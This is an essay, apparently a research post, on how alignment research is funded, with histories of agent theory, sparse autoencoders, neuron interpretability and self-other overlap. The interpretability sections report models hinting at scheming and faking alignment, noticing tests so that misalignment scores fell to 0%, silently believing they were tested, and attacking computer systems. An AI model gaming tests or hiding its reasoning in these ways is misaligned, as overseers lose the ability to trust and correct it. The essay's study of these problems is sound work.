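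In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do some very simple tasks. The usual example is answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the network answers yes when the weights of the inputs that are on total more than a threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. Each input alone must produce a yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be greater than *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, and the network wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

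Researchers knew that a second layer solves this problem, but nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert offered the opinion, without proof, that adding layers would be fruitless. Interest in neural networks had already begun to fade, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Funding and students went to symbolic AI, which gives computers explicit rules and facts.

Neural networks came back into fashion in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from an error through every layer to calculate how to change each weight. The revival lasted about a decade. In the 1990s many researchers moved to methods such as support vector machines, which worked well on the small datasets of the time and were guaranteed to find the best solution to their training problem. Neural networks were slow to train and had no such guarantee.

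### CIFAR's bet and the results of 2012

Hinton went to Canada in 1987 partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship, according to CIFAR. In the early 2000s, when jobs and funding in AI were scarce, he had about ten students in Toronto. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, told Toronto Life that "we were outsiders".

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). It brought Hinton and Bengio together with Yann LeCun, who shared their interest in neural networks (Farrow, 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’*). Hinton directed the programme until 2013.

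The decisive result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest. Programs trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The Toronto network missed the right answer on 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

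The critics were right that single-layer networks were too weak, and that deeper ones performed poorly with the methods, data and computers of the time. The 2012 network relied on backpropagation, which was by then decades old, but also on graphics chips and a collection of labelled images that did not exist in the 1990s. The critics were wrong to treat these limits as permanent. Supporters of neural networks made mistakes too. The technique that revived interest in 2006, training a network one layer at a time before using backpropagation, played no part in the 2012 result. Hinton had also predicted, while neural networks were out of favour, that they would make sense of a great deal of data about the brain and have many new applications. So far the prediction about applications has been borne out much more clearly than the one about the brain.

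Neural network research was kept alive by university posts, a small supply of students, commercial uses such as reading handwritten cheques, and a patient funder, CIFAR. CIFAR did not have to believe that neural networks would win. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, its first programme, which began in 1983, included Hinton but also contributed to knowledge representation, a central topic of symbolic AI.

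CIFAR has an interest in telling this story, and its money may have mattered less than the story implies. A Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber was also training deep networks on graphics chips, and won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. Neural networks would probably have succeeded without CIFAR, though perhaps some years later and with fewer people ready to use them.

CIFAR's support was cheap compared with what followed. It paid mainly for fellowships and meetings, while universities and other funders covered most of the salaries and research costs. But the full cost of a breakthrough includes the programmes that fail. If a programme like this costs half a million dollars a year for nine years, and one in twenty leads to a breakthrough, each breakthrough costs $90 million. The funder also needs patience, since 25 years passed between Hinton's fellowship and the ImageNet result.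 A reviewer assessing the evidence after ten years would have found support vector machines ahead and had a respectable case for stopping.

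## Where alignment money and researchers go

CIFAR could support neural networks cheaply because universities already paid most of the salaries. Alignment researchers have less of that support. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors. An unpopular agenda's prospects therefore depend a good deal on how many donors there are and what they like.

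Manifund's bulletin gives these estimates, in millions of dollars, for AI safety as a whole, including governance and training:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no estimate | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
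| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles. Funding is as concentrated as if it came from just under two equal-sized funders in 2025 and about three in 2026 (the inverse of the sum of each funder's squared share). These figures count some money twice because funders give to each other.

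Neither column shows alignment research separately. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

More funders should help an unpopular agenda. In the earlier example, having three independent funders instead of one more than doubled a penalised proposal's chance. But the funders must accept applications and judge them independently, and several of the entries above draw on Dustin Moskovitz's money. Funders' wealth may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of both Moskovitz's and Jaan Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient's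 chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so in November. If AI companies' valuations collapsed, an agenda with three backers could lose all of them at once.

### What the grant lists leave out

The largest public record of AI safety grants is Manifund's database, Trace. It covered $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants by November. Trace is useful for looking up who paid a given organisation, but less reliable for working out how much each agenda receives. Manifund explains that AI assigns most of the subject labels and staff guess the totals of funders that don't report. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million that Trace records.

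Even the biggest funder, Coefficient, leaves large grants out of its published lists. By the autumn of 2026, its public database showed about $287 million of AI grants for the year, but lacked three that Coefficient had announced elsewhere: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Together these come to more than $240 million, nearly as much as all the AI grants listed for the year. Two of the three are largely for mathematical work, so anyone who relied on the database would have greatly underestimated Coefficient's support for theory.

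Work inside AI companies is a bigger omission. A company's safety team doesn't receive grants, so grant databases don't include its salaries and computing costs, and an agenda pursued mostly inside companies will appear to have little funding. The databases also leave out rejected proposals.

### One grant of $160 million and sixty that share £27 million

Resolution, formerly Sequent, is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that wants to use AI to speed up alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

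UK AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million, or about $36 million, so the Resolution grant is more than four times as large. The project also spread its money much more widely. The 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and UK AISI chose work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study how incentives and information could keep AI systems in check, including whether a system should deliberately forget some of what it learns. They probably wouldn't find a mentor on a typical alignment fellowship. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the fund, about a fifth of the total, partly to support conceptual approaches outside the leading companies.

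In Kitcher's model, some approaches need a critical mass, which Resolution could reach but a £450,000 project could not. (That is the Alignment Project's average if its first sixty projects share all the money.) But Resolution's leaders will now decide which kinds of theory get most of the money for theory. Someone whose mathematical agenda they think is hopeless might be no better off than before. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outsiders, which helps if it goes to people its leaders disagree with.

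### How the field divides

*A genealogy of AI safety* is a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026 that tracks money and attention by research agenda and estimates how many preprints appear on each topic. Of the $764 million in grants it itemises, about $326 million went to fieldbuilding, a category that includes large government programmes, and about $1 million went to interpretability. But preprints on mechanistic interpretability and related methods rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

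If that $1 million had paid for nothing but the 657 preprints from 2025, each would have cost about $1,500. Other funders must also have paid for this work, whether companies, universities, or philanthropists through grants that the dataset doesn't label as interpretability. The dataset's headline finding, that attention to interpretability is 37 times ahead of its funding, therefore mostly reflects money missing from the dataset. For the same reason, I would not put much weight on its claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset records $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, which is less than Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025 alone.

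The broader trend in the dataset is easier to believe, though it too depends on which events the dataset includes. Foundations and strategy, the category that includes the mathematical study of idealised agents, fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety work, most of it empirical, rose to about 60%.

Staff numbers fit this pattern. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds the most people in miscellaneous technical research, the safety of language models, and interpretability. The miscellaneous group consists mostly of experiments on topics such as jailbreaks and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do). This catch-all category is the largest, which suggests that any division of the field is rough.

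Fellowship projects are an early sign of where newcomers will end up. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp advertised, and labelled each by theme. Garg aptly compares each project to a bet by a senior researcher, but the list covers only what mentors want to supervise. It leaves out applicants' agendas that no mentor shares, and it can count a stream with ten fellows the same as a project with one.

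### Do funders discourage ambition?

In May 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun started an argument on LessWrong by complaining that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" (Braun, 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). Braun wished that the typical safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems. Braun's examples included some mechanistic interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations, and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that resembles the brain.

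Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, since AI companies push staff towards whatever currently matters to the company. Shlegeris disagreed about funding, pointing out that Byrnes has funding, and thought LessWrong readers were too credulous about novel, ambitious ideas. Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical agenda, but couldn't name an ambitious direction that deserved stronger encouragement. Shlegeris also thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. If that is right, the field's most harmful mistake of recent years was giving too much support to a popular agenda.

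Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient, offered a number. Nadeau could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year that met three conditions:

- The work was technical.
- The people doing it wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the LessWrong literature very well.
- They used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety.

That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2025, and the grant to Resolution came two months later. Nadeau added that the figure didn't settle whether funders discourage ambition, and that Coefficient wanted to spend more. Other grantmakers also look for ambitious work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* restricts its technical grants to ideas that might still apply to strongly superintelligent systems.

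This is good evidence that funders will pay for theory, but it leaves open whether they will pay for heterodox theory. Nadeau's second condition selects people who already know the field's literature, so the $40 million isn't evidence of how mathematicians with an outside view of the problem fare. Byrnes's work would probably fail the third condition. Nadeau and Shlegeris also both have a stake in the answer, since Nadeau works for Coefficient and Shlegeris's organisation is receiving more than $70 million from it.

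Braun's complaint was also milder than it first looked. All of Braun's examples had some funding, but Braun thought that someone like Byrnes could probably earn ten times as much at an AI company, and that any funder would find it hard to assess proposals without short-term milestones. Braun would have said the same of almost any research field and wasn't sure grantmakers could fix it.

Other people in the discussion doubted that ambition was the right thing to reward. One thought the least experienced researchers tend to have the most ambitious programmes, and that a higher bar for funding them was reasonable. Another had seen ambition make research worse, because people ignore interesting results they can't yet see how to scale. A funder that took this advice would turn down some correct agendas, but perhaps fewer than it would by rewarding grand claims, which are easy for any applicant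 to make.

### Few people can judge the proposals

One commenter in Braun's thread blamed a shortage of judges, because ambitious proposals are often so hard to follow that only a few dozen people could evaluate them seriously, even with a lot of effort. The commenter's list of suitable evaluators had ten to twenty names, and the commenter wanted those same people doing the research. They also tend to hold strong opinions that make them unfavorable to most proposals they read. The commenter put 80% confidence in this account, but had never been present for a funding decision on work outside the dominant machine-learning approach.

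Suppose that 20 people can judge such proposals and that two of them favour a particular agenda. A panel of three drawn at random will include neither of them 72% of the time. If one of the two is the applicant, and so can't serve, the figure rises to 84%. A proposal reviewed by a panel without either supporter is at the same disadvantage as one with no supporters on an NIH committee, even if nobody on the panel dislikes it.

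Recruiting judges from other fields is hard. Commenters doubted that good judgement in another science carries over to alignment, and thought the most likely recruits would be machine-learning engineers, who would favour machine-learning approaches. MATS has tried to teach research judgement, with mixed results, partly because it takes a long time to find out whether a fellow's judgement has improved. Braun suggested the simpler option of using existing experts more, since leading interpretability researchers could assess many more proposals than funders send them. Braun expected the same in other areas, so part of the shortage of judges may be due to funders not asking the experts who are available.

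Funders are short of staff as well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they distribute the $1.85 billion that Manifund estimates for 2026, that averages at least $30 million each, or 300 grants of $100,000 a year, more than one every working day. A conscientious grantmaker with that workload will look for large organisations to fund, and a lone researcher with an odd idea will lose out whatever the grantmaker thinks of the idea. *We're building grantmaking.ai* makes a similar point, that the established funders suit larger grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. Its writers had a stake in this claim because they were setting up a scheme to fill that gap, but the arithmetic supports it.

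Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient, acknowledged that a lack of grantmakers had limited its giving. But when the organisation tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. This is the closest a major alignment funder has come to a direct search for false negatives, and it counts against the idea that great unfunded proposals are plentiful. It is weaker evidence about heterodox agendas, because the same organisation decided which projects were excellent and because a project needs some money before it is ready for more. Open Philanthropy later widened its search. It says its 2025 request for proposals came with a guide to 21 research directions, including theoretical approaches.

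### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mostly on theory, made a broader complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of those that stand between humanity and survival, and compared them to the drunk in an old joke who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

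A field can drift away from its hardest problems even if nobody rejects work on them. Most newcomers who attack these problems make no progress. Some give up, and others move to an easier problem, where they get results, jobs and students. Suppose that a first generation is split evenly between hard and easy problems, and that 10% of those working on hard problems and 50% of those working on easy ones succeed enough to train others. If students follow their mentors, 17% of the second generation and 4% of the third will work on hard problems. Wentworth added a psychological cause, that people who glimpse how hard a problem is tend to flinch away from it, and wanted the field to recruit people with the technical ability of a physics postdoc.

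Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that incentives around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were about as much to blame, since money and status there encourage people to adopt convenient beliefs. Researchers who experiment on current models could instead answer that they get regular evidence of whether they are wrong, whereas someone who has spent ten years on a hard problem without results may be brave or confused, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The selection in my example would also drive people away from a hard problem that was a dead end, so a shortage of people working on a problem isn't evidence that it matters.

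Which problems are tractable has changed since 2024. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have better ways of checking their answers than people who chase scores on experimental measures. If so, researchers' preference for tractable problems could start to draw them towards mathematics. They would favour questions precise enough to settle by proof and neglect the confused early stage of research, when people are still working out what to prove.

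In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that does its own alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers, and most disagreed that current work was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human level. This gives only limited support to heterodox agendas, because respondents could think the field is behind either because it neglects the right ideas or because it has the right ideas but too few people. The results may also be biased, since AE Studio promotes neglected approaches and researchers chose whether to take part.

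### The charge of insularity

Wentworth's selection process would work in a field where people didn't know each other. The magazine Transformer describes a close-knit field in which funders and researchers share offices, friends and homes in a few cities, so that "a select few ideas can come to dominate". Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found when vetting applicants for a new team that people he already knew were much easier to deal with, because he had to check strangers from scratch. He had nothing against the strangers' ideas. A grantmaker with $30 million to give away has an even stronger reason to favor people they already know. This puts people with heterodox views at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to be strangers.

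Insularity can also produce false positives. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer. Another group of researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The group didn't dismiss the risk of scheming, but worried that a small set of overlapping authors were interpreting one another's results too generously. A close community can be too easy on ideas it likes for the same reason it overlooks ideas from outside, and more outside reviewers would help with both problems.

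### What would count as evidence of suppression

Grant totals can disprove some strong claims, such as the claim that funders won't pay for mathematical alignment research. They do, in amounts that would have seemed unrealistic a few years ago. But grant totals can't explain why an agenda gets only 2% of the money. Perhaps few people proposed it, their proposals were poor, or reviewers marked them down. Telling these apart requires knowing how many proposals researchers submitted for each agenda and how good they were, and no major alignment funder publishes that.

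A list of refused grants would need to include the reasons for refusal. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for Wentworth, saying it objected to Wentworth's public statements. The fund had already paid an earlier grant. Without the reason, a database would show a prominent critic of mainstream alignment research losing money. That would look like suppression of a research agenda, although the fund's stated reason was unrelated to the research.

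Even good records from a single round might not reveal much. Suppose a call like the Alignment Project's, with 800 applications and 60 grants, receives 40 applications from one heterodox agenda. If they are as good as the rest and reviewers are fair, three should win. A penalty of half a standard deviation, the size used in the earlier example, would reduce that to about one. But the agenda would win one grant or none 19% of the time even with fair reviewers, so that result would be weak evidence of bias. Over five such rounds, the expected totals would be 15 grants without the penalty and five with it, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Funders could gather enough data sooner by pooling their records, although these would still omit people who never applied. Someone who doesn't share the funders' views would need to sort the proposals by agenda and judge their quality.

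## Alignment agendas that lost or regained favour

Alignment funders don't publish the proposals they reject, so another way to look for suppressed agendas is to follow a few agendas over the years. Four have well-documented histories: the mathematical theory of agents, mechanistic interpretability, the reading of single neurons, and AE Studio's search for neglected approaches. They show some of the ways an agenda can lose support, and a refused grant was not the main cause in any of them. The four cases are no guide to how often the field loses a correct idea, because they were picked for their changes in fortune, and an agenda that vanished unnoticed would not be among them.

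### The mathematical theory of agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted people to understand powerful AI in theory before they built it. Its researchers studied how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, hoping to find principles that would hold however capable the agent became.

One of their problems concerned an agent that builds a smarter successor. Suppose the agent reasons within a mathematical theory *T*, and the successor will take any action that it can prove in *T* to be safe. Before building it, the agent wants to prove that whatever *T* proves safe really is safe. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" only for statements *S* that *T* can already prove. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions itself, which defeats the purpose of building something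 smarter. It could instead give the successor a weaker theory than its own, but then each generation would have a weaker theory than the last.

MIRI's best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices count as good probabilities if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, the market can't keep pricing claims such as "this distant digit of pi is 7" at 20 cents if the digits have no pattern that traders can exploit. Someone could keep selling shares at an average profit of 10 cents, so the price must eventually fall to about 10 cents. MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that meets this condition, though it is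 far too slow to use.

Many academics doubted alignment research as a whole. Transformer criticises LessWrong for endorsing unsubstantiated claims, such as that AI systems will be rational agents, or that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. David Krueger wrote that such claims lead some established researchers to think people on the site are confident and ignorant. But alignment researchers also made their work hard to judge. When Krueger asked those outside academia why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers.

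In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, asked outside academics to review MIRI's research. It also came away with strong reservations, but still gave MIRI $500,000. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. In 2020 it gave another $7.7 million.

In 2018 MIRI's leaders announced new lines of research, which they kept mostly secret, and in 2020 they said that these had largely failed. In 2024 they made policy and public communication their priorities because they no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and the team working on the theory of agents left. By then, the most capable AI systems were neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, with no explicit goals or proofs for the theory to describe.

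Part of MIRI's view of the problem has held up better than its proposed solution. MIRI had warned about systems that pursue their own goals, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists behaviours that earlier models didn't exhibit, including hints of scheming and of pretending to be aligned. But these behaviours are not evidence that logical induction would help stop them.

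By 2026 theory had funding again, most visibly in the $160 million grant to Resolution. Much of the newly funded work addresses different questions from MIRI's, for example about learning theory or incentives, so its popularity doesn't vindicate the older programme. "Suppressed but correct" describes MIRI's case poorly. Academics ignored its work for years, but its own leaders ended the programme while they still had money, and nobody has shown that the programme was correct or that it was a dead end.

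### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability had the opposite problem. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Even allowing for students and academics among them, that is a large share of a field with about 600 full-time technical workers.

Interpretability was appealing because, if people could read a model's goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to infer them from its behaviour, which a deceptive model could fake. There were also more mundane reasons to join the field. Transformer quotes the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

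Dan Hendrycks called the surge misguided and argued that a model occupying terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Buck Shlegeris complained that the surge used resources that could have gone to other work.

Much of the effort went into sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that translate the activity inside a model into a longer list of "features", most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. If **x** is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at some point, the autoencoder computes features **f** and uses them to produce a reconstruction **x̂**. In a simple version, training minimises

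‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. The team later decided that relying on this measure had been a mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial error meant for understanding the model. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which seems to have been largely false. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a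 person or place.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. It would instead start from a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. The team gave an example from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the standard alignment tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at noticing tests. When a team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

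Anthropic's own interpretability team has since moved the same way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems.

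One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activity, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction means the description preserved a lot of information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

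In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor, and concludes: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." This is too strict, because a monitor that is sometimes wrong can still help investigators decide where to look. But if they don't understand the mechanism, it will be harder to know when a monitor that passed its tests has stopped working.

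The best evidence that the field overinvested in autoencoders comes from the people who did the work. DeepMind's team thought autoencoders had some use but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them. A team has little reason to say this about its own recent research unless it believes it. The decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic aren't fully independent, though, because DeepMind took its leading example from Lindsey's team. Neither decision shows that full reverse-engineering is impossible. DeepMind's team said that it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment, and that others shouldn't necessarily stop.

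This agenda was popular and, in its most ambitious form, unproven. The retreat from it could also go too far. If everyone follows the two companies, few people will be left to notice if reverse-engineering becomes easier. In the autumn of 2026, some researchers argued that it had just become easier.

### Reading single neurons

A neuron in a language model computes one number, called its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the information passing through the model. In many recent models, the activation is a product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles because each may have its own meaning.

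Studying neurons one at a time is the oldest approach to understanding deep networks, and early studies found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts. Researchers then found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand.

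The main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. With two neurons and three concepts, for example, each concept can be represented as an arrow on a plane whose axes are the two neurons' activations, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Activating one concept at full strength then gives a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two, which the network can remove by discarding negative readings. Errors occur only when two concepts are present together, which happens about three times in 10,000 if each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. The network can therefore store an extra concept with few errors, but at least one neuron now responds to all three.

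If real networks work like this, reading individual neurons is hopeless, and researchers first need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts. Early measurements seemed to confirm this. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, a person who tried to explain individual neurons gave the typical one 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project the same year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

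Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and helped to find the original evidence for superposition, now thinks that the field misread it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the case in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In the best-known example, a car concept appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use, but no later part of the network uses that combination. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new network's last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds, and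 didn't combine unrelated ones.

Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Much of what looked like a mixture seems to come from a neuron extending its job over time. One neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its jobs unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

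Others had already begun to reconsider neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) then tested a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those sub-networks, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and a model given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

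A 2.9% increase in error is equivalent to training the model with roughly 45% less computing, under an early scaling law in which error is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of the computing used for training.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported a partly independent test from Anthropic's fellowship programme, which looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a passage about the writer of the Gospel of John, so it appears to have two unrelated jobs only if judged by its inputs. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as believers in superposition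 had said, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

Some critics doubt how much this helps anyone understand a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) if their error is allowed to rise by 2.9%. Within the same family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

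| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 600 million, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If 90% of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model had a single function, about 29,000 would still need a more complicated explanation, and researchers would also have to work out what all the neurons do together. The group hasn't yet tested the 90% figure. Another LessWrong author, testingthewaters (2026), recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A description that predicts a neuron's response to ordinary text could fail on the unusual inputs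 that matter most for safety.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons could also be used to change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can.

Of the four histories, this is the closest to "suppressed but correct", though both words need qualifying. No funder is known to have excluded neuron research, and some researchers kept doing it throughout. Most left because the early results looked bad, and with fewer people testing neurons, researchers were less likely to discover that the models and tools were at fault. In Zollman's model, a community can likewise abandon the better method after a few unlucky trials. It may also have mattered who reopened the question. Cammarata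 had helped to establish the view criticised in the essay, so nobody could attribute the criticism to ignorance of the field. A newcomer with the same argument might have found fewer readers.

Neurons have become fashionable again. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. This attention is no better evidence for the new view than the popularity of sparse autoencoders was for the old one.

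### AE Studio and self-other overlap

AE Studio, the software company that surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, deliberately looks for neglected ideas. It collects suggestions from researchers, builds quick prototypes and lends engineers to theorists who need them. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 people do this work full-time. AE Studio particularly wants methods with a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a model safer. A method with a negative tax would also make the model more useful, so companies would want to adopt it even apart from its safety benefit.

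The company's best-known example is self-other overlap. It takes its inspiration from neuroscience, where some studies have found that unusually altruistic people respond to another person's pain more as they do to their own. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried to produce something similar in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they concerned the model or somebody else, and compared the model's internal activations **a** on the two. Training then reduced the average squared difference between them:

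*L* = (1/*d*) Σ (*a*ᵢ(self) − *a*ᵢ(other))²

where *d* is the number of activations. The idea is that deceiving someone requires a model to represent the other person's beliefs and interests separately from its own, so shrinking the difference should make deception harder.

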